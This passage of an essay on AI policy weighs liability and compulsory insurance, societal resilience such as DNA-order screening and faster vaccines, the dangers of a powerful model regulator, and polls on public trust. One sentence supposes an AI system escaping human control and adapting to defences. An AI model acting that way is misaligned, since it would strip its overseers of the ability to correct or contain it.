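Courts could also make companies pay for the harm they cause, without anyone approving models in advance. In the earlier example, the company earned 6 by doing the safety work and 10 by skipping it, with a 10% chance of harm worth 80. If the company had to pay for all the harm, skipping the work would earn it only 2 on average, so it would do the work. It would need no instructions from a regulator and could use what it knew about its own model.

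But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets covered only 30 of the 80, its expected bill would be 3, and skipping the work would be worth 7. Liability works in this example only if the company can pay at least 40. Compulsory insurance would help, although insurers would struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model had caused the attack. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes. Congress made nuclear operators carry insurance but also capped what the whole industry would have to pay, now at about $16 billion.

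Kapoor and colleagues would rely less on controlling models. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience to an engineered virus could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines faster. If such measures halved the deaths from an attack, they would halve every expected loss in the table. They would work equally well if the attacker used a foreign model or one that people had already downloaded.

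This is a good reason not to spend everything on a gatekeeper. Resilience also reduces the damage when the gatekeeper is captured or mistaken. But vaccine factories take years to build, and a government may have to decide about a model next month. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI system that escapes human control, since such a system might adapt to the defences. Somebody still has to choose which defences to fund, and because that choice depends on priorities, voters have as good a claim to be heard on it as on whether to release a model.

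### Power over every model

An agency strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also punish a company that had annoyed the government, or favour large developers that could afford its paperwork. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. A regulator that reviewed models' answers about politics would be especially dangerous. In the United States, *Slaughter* makes these risks worse because the president could control the agency's evidence, verdict and penalties.

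The obvious protection is to divide those powers. One body could measure a model's risks and publish the results, while another decided whether to allow its release and had to defend that decision in court. The law could limit both to catastrophic harm and forbid them to judge political content. Dividing the work would slow decisions and let each body blame the other, but a president would have to corrupt two institutions instead of one.

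Without an agency, power over AI would still be concentrated, but in a few companies, which already decide what their models will refuse to do for people around the world. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that making these decisions well doesn't give companies the right to make them. People also need to recognise who made the rules, understand the reasons and have an impartial way to challenge a decision. By that standard, an agency that worked in secret would have little more legitimacy than a company that did.

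The public seems to distrust both government and the AI industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of those listed. In Labow's poll, 39% thought neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

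These answers show support for independence, but not necessarily for an independent regulator. Experts outside government can publish a warning, but once the law lets them block a model, they are part of the government and may lose some of the trust that led to their appointment. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% backed independent safety standards, but they were not choosing between particular limits. People who trust experts more than politicians may still want to be consulted, as the headline of Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) suggests.
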